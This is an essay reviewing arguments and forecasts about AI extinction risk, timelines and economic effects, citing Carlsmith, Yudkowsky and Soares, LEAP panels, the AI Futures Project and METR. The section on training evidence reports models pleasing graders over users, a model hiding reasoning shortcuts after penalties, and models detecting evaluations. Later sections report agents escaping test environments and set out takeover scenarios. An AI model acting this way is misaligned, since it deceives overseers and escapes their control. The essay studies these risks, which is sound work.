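Estimating premises one at a time can inflate the total. Someone who has no idea whether an unfamiliar claim is true tends to pick a number near the middle. If a premise deserves 4% and a forecaster gives it 40%, the total comes out ten times too high, and the mistake is hard to spot because 40% looks cautious. Carlsmith has a similar worry about the whole picture, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

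As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but he admits he was already used to the original six premises. The errors run in both directions and each could be large, so the numbers are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the size of the risk.

### The case for near-certainty

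In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think human extinction is almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They do not forecast a date, but they expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments prevent it, because companies are trying to and nothing in physics rules it out.

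*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this argument. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in new circumstances. Training it to succeed at difficult tasks makes it act as though it wants to succeed.

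It is hard to predict what an AI will pursue outside training. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful could give it strange, unintended goals that people would only obstruct.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would have no hope of winning the resulting conflict, and compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and a superintelligence could copy itself within minutes. Developers can learn from failures in weak systems, but they could not learn from a failure in a system able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive it.

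For anyone who accepts all this, the second to fifth premises are almost certain once superintelligence exists, and the main open question is whether governments will stop companies from building it. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For the probabilities of five premises to multiply to 99.5%, they must average about 99.9%.

The evidence in the book does not justify that much confidence. Much of it is analogies with evolution, space probes and nuclear reactors, which can make an outcome plausible but hardly 99.9% certain. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also criticise the book for lacking evidence, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of premises in the book that are not fully explained.

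The risk could still be very large even if extinction is not near-certain. A reader who gives each of the last four premises a 70% probability arrives at a 24% chance of extinction once superintelligence exists.

### Limits to capability

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gives extinction from AI a probability of 0%, according to Amadori and colleagues. He has long argued that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

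Results from 2026 make it harder to argue that AI will stall well below human ability. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it begins taking over the world. The hypothesis was still unproved when Kraus reviewed the book in December 2025, and Claude has since helped to prove it. But AI does best where a computer can check its answers, so the proof is weaker evidence that AI could gain Sable's other abilities.

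Much of the remaining dispute about capability is over timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, thirty years before Carlsmith's deadline. LeCun also expects machines to surpass people eventually, so his 0% estimate depends mainly on his view of what goals they will have.

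### Goals that developers choose

LeCun thinks engineers will build objectives and guardrails into AI, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also objects that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software, which people can read. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that accurate prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment. The article counters that a system unable to run experiments would simply predict less well.

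Reason is probably right about systems that only predict, but companies also sell agents, and training now shapes how those agents act. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, writes in his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (Christiano, 2026) that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. Developers do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earned a reward. How an agent pursues a goal therefore comes largely from training, and engineers cannot find it by reading code, as they could with a conventional program.

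The argument requires only that an AI have a goal that power would help it achieve, even if it has no desire to dominate. An AI that does short, narrow tasks has little use for power, so developers could avoid part of the risk by building only that kind. However, businesses will pay a great deal for agents that can run long projects by themselves.

### Evidence about whether training works

The best reason to doubt the third premise is that today's AI systems mostly behave well, and developers can retrain those that do not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important ones. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how strongly the good behaviour of current systems suggests that much more powerful ones will also behave well.

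Hinton, quoted by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, warns that an AI can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and other researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, investigated how such a gap develops. They took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often.

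That result supports the third premise, because further training made the model less faithful to the people it was supposed to serve. But this run included no safety training, and pleasing a grader is very different from seeking power over humanity.

Penalising bad behaviour can also hide it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. The model then discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

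Developers' ratings of their own models are more reassuring. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model overstepped its limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Developers can evidently reduce a particular fault greatly, which counts against the third premise for models at today's level. But Anthropic was rating its own product, and neither the rating nor the test covers superintelligence.

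Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This removes some of the evidence against the third premise, but does not show that the premise is true.

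### Power in the physical world

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. The slow physical steps that could limit economic growth would also delay a superintelligence. Kraus doubts that a system only moderately smarter than people could overcome every such obstacle. Such a system might also face billions of other AI agents, some helping humans monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to control those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another.

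If people gradually handed decisions over to an AI, it might not need new weapons to gain power. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push businesses into doing this. Carlsmith thinks an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services. Physical obstacles, though a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, are therefore a weaker reason to doubt a gradual one. But a gradual takeover would give people longer to notice and respond.

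People might survive even a permanent AI takeover. For instance, training might only partly fail and leave an AI with some concern for human welfare. People would then depend on that concern lasting as long as the AI stayed in control. Carlsmith's total counts both futures in which humanity survives without power and those in which it dies out, so it is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction by the route he describes.

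### Whether warning signs would bring correction

Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any that cause a trillion dollars of damage. Governments could then pass laws, and companies could withdraw dangerous products. There are precedents, since several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. Kraus finds it implausible that the developers in Sable's story do almost no safety testing and that nobody suspects AI of starting a plague.

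Correction could still fail if AI improved too quickly. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to having superhuman ability in a few months. Competition is another obstacle, because a company that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that does not.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The authorities were responding within the year, but both companies had released newer models in the meantime. So far the warning signs have brought closer scrutiny but have not slowed development much.

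### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. On 9 November, opening a lecture series hosted by Hinton in Toronto, he warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

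By a takeover he means that AI systems are in charge and people are as helpless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon afterwards. He did not say that everyone would die, so his figures are for an existential catastrophe, not extinction.

Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, and he compared the three-year risk at that pace to a coin flip. He also gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. Together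 these numbers imply that, at full speed, superintelligence would have a more than 30% chance of leading to a takeover.

He is concerned partly because AI research could be automated. He writes that within six months of AI being able to do all of it, methods might improve more than they have in nearly a decade. He also worries that rewarding agents for high marks could lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. He had long considered this possible in theory, and he thinks recent incidents show that it can happen in practice. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

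Christiano also doubts that companies could slow down safely when they needed to. Unsophisticated intruders recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. If American companies paused because their models had become dangerous, a rival country could steal the methods and continue. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training methods until their security is much better, which could take six to twelve months, possibly less.

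His reasons mostly support the first and third premises, along with the claim that people would react too slowly. They are less informative about how an AI would gain power. He calls his September numbers subjective beliefs and does not claim a model that produces precise estimates. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admits that few people share his view on pausing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is also very worried about AI, reaches a similar conclusion about the near future. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls losing control during 2027 a realistic but unlikely possibility.

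In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) thinks Christiano undermines his own warning by sitting on OpenAI's board. Christiano wrote in his statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he serves on the committee that oversees the company's safety work.

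## What panels forecast for AI progress, the economy and daily life

Christiano's estimates are one person's judgement. In a survey panel, hundreds of people answer the same questions, so one unusual opinion has little effect on the result. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, started in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028.

At its launch LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the Forecasting Research Institute weights the public's answers to match the US population. About once a month the institute sends out a new wave of questions.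 Topics include robotics and cybercrime, and the wave behind *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* included questions about the valuations of technology companies.

On many questions, each panellist gives a range, such as the years by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an event. The institute usually reports the group's median, or middle, answer, which can hide a lot of disagreement. When the institute asked what share of 2040 sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, the top quarter of experts said at least 50% and the bottom quarter said 10% or less.

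*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three waves, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. For example, suppose one expert expects 10% and another 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their own uncertainty contributes a variance of 5² = 25. Disagreement contributes another 25, because each expert is 5 points from their average of 15%. Recruiting more experts would make the estimates of both parts more precise but would not reduce either part.

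The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not systematically more sceptical than people from the AI industry.

### Work, electricity and companions

In the 2025 waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public expected 10%. Manifold's play-money market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* uses LEAP's wording, so it will be resolved using a later edition of the St. Louis Fed's survey or a similar study.

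Using AI for an hour of work saves only part of that hour. At the ratio of saved to assisted hours in the Fed's August 2025 survey, using AI for 18% of hours would save about 5% of working time, which would raise productivity by a little under 3%. That is about four times what Acemoglu predicted for a whole decade, but still modest in an economy that normally grows by 2% a year.

The experts' median forecast was that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if it followed the previous trend.

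The experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. They expected the share of adults who use AI daily for companionship, emotional support or a simulated relationship to rise from 6% in 2025 to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The median expert forecast that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27%, while the public forecast 12%. Across comparable forecasts, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

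### How large a change by 2040

Forecasts of single statistics do not show whether AI will be transformative overall, so the institute uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Transformation begins at Level 8, which covers technologies of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9, a technology of the millennium, and Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

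The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, 24% at Level 9 and 11% at Level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance of transformation by 2040. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, or about 66% in total. In 2025 the experts' total was 63% and the public's was 43%.

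The table compares the three groups. Its first two rows cover only people who answered both times. "Time horizon" is the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success on a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's expected level in 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
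| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters changed their answers the most. The largest group of them chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" nine months later. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. It will be hard to tell who was right, because no statistic can show whether AI in 2040 matters as much as electricity did.

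The time-horizon forecasts are easier to check, and the experts' answers fit together oddly. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to more than double by December, then take until 2030 to more than double again. One reason may be that people answer each question separately, without checking that their answers form a consistent trend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

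### What "AGI by 2050" means

Wave 8 also covered AGI. To qualify, an AI system has to be on sale and meet two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters each gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Panellists also estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 2047.

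The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40% (0.8 × 50%). The probability is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people.

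The test is also strict. An AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant would still fail if it were worse than good professionals at one other desk job, or if it cost ten times as much as they do. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute instead defines the test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Some forecasters might give different dates for the two versions.

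### A misread question about slow and rapid progress

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The moderate one lies in between. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

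The institute first published these figures as probabilities, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected in November 2025 for two reasons. A scenario can be the "best match" without everything in its description coming true. More importantly, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

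The same applies to LEAP. A panellist might be almost certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to vote "rapid", because people interpret the same evidence differently. The correct answer for "rapid" would then be 20%, even if the panellist gave rapid progress only a 3% chance. Vote shares match probabilities only in special cases, such as when a panellist expects everyone to vote the same way. The institute corrected its report. The answers show that the average expert expected the panel to be divided in 2030, with "moderate" the most popular choice.

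The AGI question does not have this fault, because panellists estimated the chance that a majority would agree. Forecasts of what would happen if progress were rapid do not have it either, but nobody can combine them into an overall prediction by giving the rapid case a weight of 23%.

### Growth, health and happiness if AI advances quickly

Wave 10, from June and July 2026, includes several such conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that if AI progress is rapid by 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. At 5% a year, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of 35. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

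By 2050 in the rapid scenario, AI would have matched or surpassed the best humans for twenty years, yet growth would be only a sixth of the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. The panel evidently expects slow steps elsewhere in the economy to hold growth back a great deal. The median expert expected developing economies to grow at close to 6% even with rapid progress, about as fast as they grew in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual path out of poverty.

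Forecasters can differ about growth because they disagree about how fast AI will advance or about what advanced AI would do. Karger and colleagues separate these two questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which they surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Anna gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 5% if it happens and 2% if it does not, so her overall forecast is

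0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6%.

Ben agrees with Anna about how AI progress would affect the economy but gives rapid progress an 80% chance, so he forecasts growth of 4.4%. Chloe, like Anna, gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but she thinks it would bring growth of 20%, so her forecast is 5.6%. News about AI's abilities would bring Anna's and Ben's forecasts closer together, but good news would push Anna's and Chloe's further apart, because they disagree only about what happens after rapid progress.

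Wave 10 suggests that disagreement and doubt like Chloe's are important. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert forecasts 5% growth for 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not be enough to predict its effect on the economy.

The panel expected larger gains in health. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts US life expectancy at 95 in 2100, compared with 85 if it is slow and 79 now. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from about 2.5 million to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress, and to 1.65 million with slow progress. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of this fall, since poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high today.

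The panels expected people to rate their lives about the same in 2040 as they do now. In a worldwide survey that uses a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, regardless of how quickly AI advanced. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much.

Experts also estimated that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. If that is right, AI is worth far more to users than most of them pay for it. But heavy users raise the average, and value that users don't pay for doesn't help repay the companies' investors.

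Wave 9, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran a few weeks before Wave 10, covered harms from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public, again expecting AI to have less effect, gave 35%.

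### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project expects far faster change than the panels do. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI research being automated in 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that, by the summer of 2026, AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 13 to 17 months.

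In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

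One of their methods, simple enough to do by hand, uses "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes this doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

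The weakness is the starting uplift of 2. A METR study had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees had reported about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

Three months later the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is a higher bar than an automated coder: a company would rather lose all its human researchers than this AI, even if they were the best in the world. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, but gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually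 all tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The group reached these dates in several ways:

| What the method extends or adjusts | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
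| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods draw on evidence from one company over about a year. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. In August, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it apparently was by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that came out right. If those runs were right for the wrong reasons, their predictions for 2027 could be badly off. The group has looked for the model's mistake but has not reached strong conclusions.

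### METR's report on Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

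The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

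Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR found no bottleneck holding progress back, but understood that AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training.

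Outsiders cannot check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones, but readers have to trust its judgement about what the evidence shows. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

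Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and could have gained from looking fast, but in August it had publicly reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR thought that report understated the acceleration. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

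Doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than that, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of the work done, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times as much work.

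In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about twelve times faster. The match is suggestive, but the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the redacted material.

The main competing explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, were introduced. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. If that was the same jump arriving late, it is only weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. The lower estimate for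 all developers fits this explanation. However, the explanation does not account for whatever METR saw in the redacted evidence, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 but not by October 2026.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks people have drawn too much from them. Part of the speed-up may have come from Anthropic giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses for training. Even if AI caused all of it, he argues, the findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything. That step might require data from other fields that research inside an AI company could not supply.

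Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later.

### Why the dates are so far apart

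Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at only one profession, and it could exist inside a single company and cost almost any amount to run. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and better than strong professionals in every desk job. Someone could expect the AI researcher in 2027 and AGI decades later if they thought Tadepalli's missing data would take that long to collect.

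Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts, though. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet most of LEAP's test. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The test's remaining conditions, a lower price and agreement by a majority of the panel, could hardly account for a difference of more than eleven years.

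The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, whereas LEAP's panellists have to allow for new laws, wars and financial crashes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by some date if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give quite different forecasts, but again not different by decades.

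Method probably matters more. The AI Futures Project extends recent trends and assumes that AI will speed them up further. Its forecasts change quickly when the pace of progress changes, whether or not the change lasts. LEAP's panellists mostly give their own judgement, and many start from the history of technologies that took decades to spread. Their forecasts change slowly, which keeps them from overreacting to temporary shifts but delays their response to lasting ones.

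The gap is wider because LEAP's AGI survey closed almost six months before METR published its findings, which surprised even people who follow AI full time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A new survey would probably move the panel's dates earlier, but Mowshowitz acknowledges that many sceptics have seen METR's report and kept their later dates.

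The two groups also differ in who joins them. The institute recruits experts for their standing in a field, and some may think about AGI only when they receive a survey. The AI Futures Project's members chose to work on AGI full time, and people who expect it soon have the most reason to do so. The project's members know more about the evidence than most of the panel, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right.

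## What probabilities forecasters give to extinction, and why they differ

Estimates of extinction risk differ even more than forecasts of AGI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several people's "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Dario Amodei 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. Hinton added that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

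These forecasters are estimating different things. Some use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Some also assume that very capable AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner use a separate symbol, p(doom|TAI), for the chance of extinction once AI can do all economically valuable work better than people. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, and the chance of such AI arriving this century at 70%, should put the chance of extinction by this route at 7%.

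In surveys and tournaments, forecasters all answer the same question, which removes some of the confusion. Their answers still range from well under 1% to about 50%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and its definition of "extinction" included a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

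*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage, the two groups joined mixed teams, and in the fourth, each mixed team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and could earn money for accuracy and for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

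Ordinary scoring does not work for forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay the winners, so a forecaster who cares only about money should answer 0%. The Brier score is also nearly useless for telling small probabilities apart. If the true chance of an event is 1%, someone who says 0.1% does worse on average than someone who says 1% by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Noticing the difference would take an enormous number of similar events.

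The institute therefore also used reciprocal scoring. Besides stating their own beliefs, participants predicted the other participants' answers, and the institute could check those predictions within months. In theory, if two teams cannot communicate and each earns money for matching the other's median, a team that expects the other to study the evidence carefully has a reason to do the same.

But reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and teams can agree without being accurate. If both teams expect the other to say 1% because 1% sounds respectable, both can score perfectly without looking at any evidence. Even a person with good private reasons for believing 10% would score higher by predicting 1%. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting 2100.

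The table shows the medians at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
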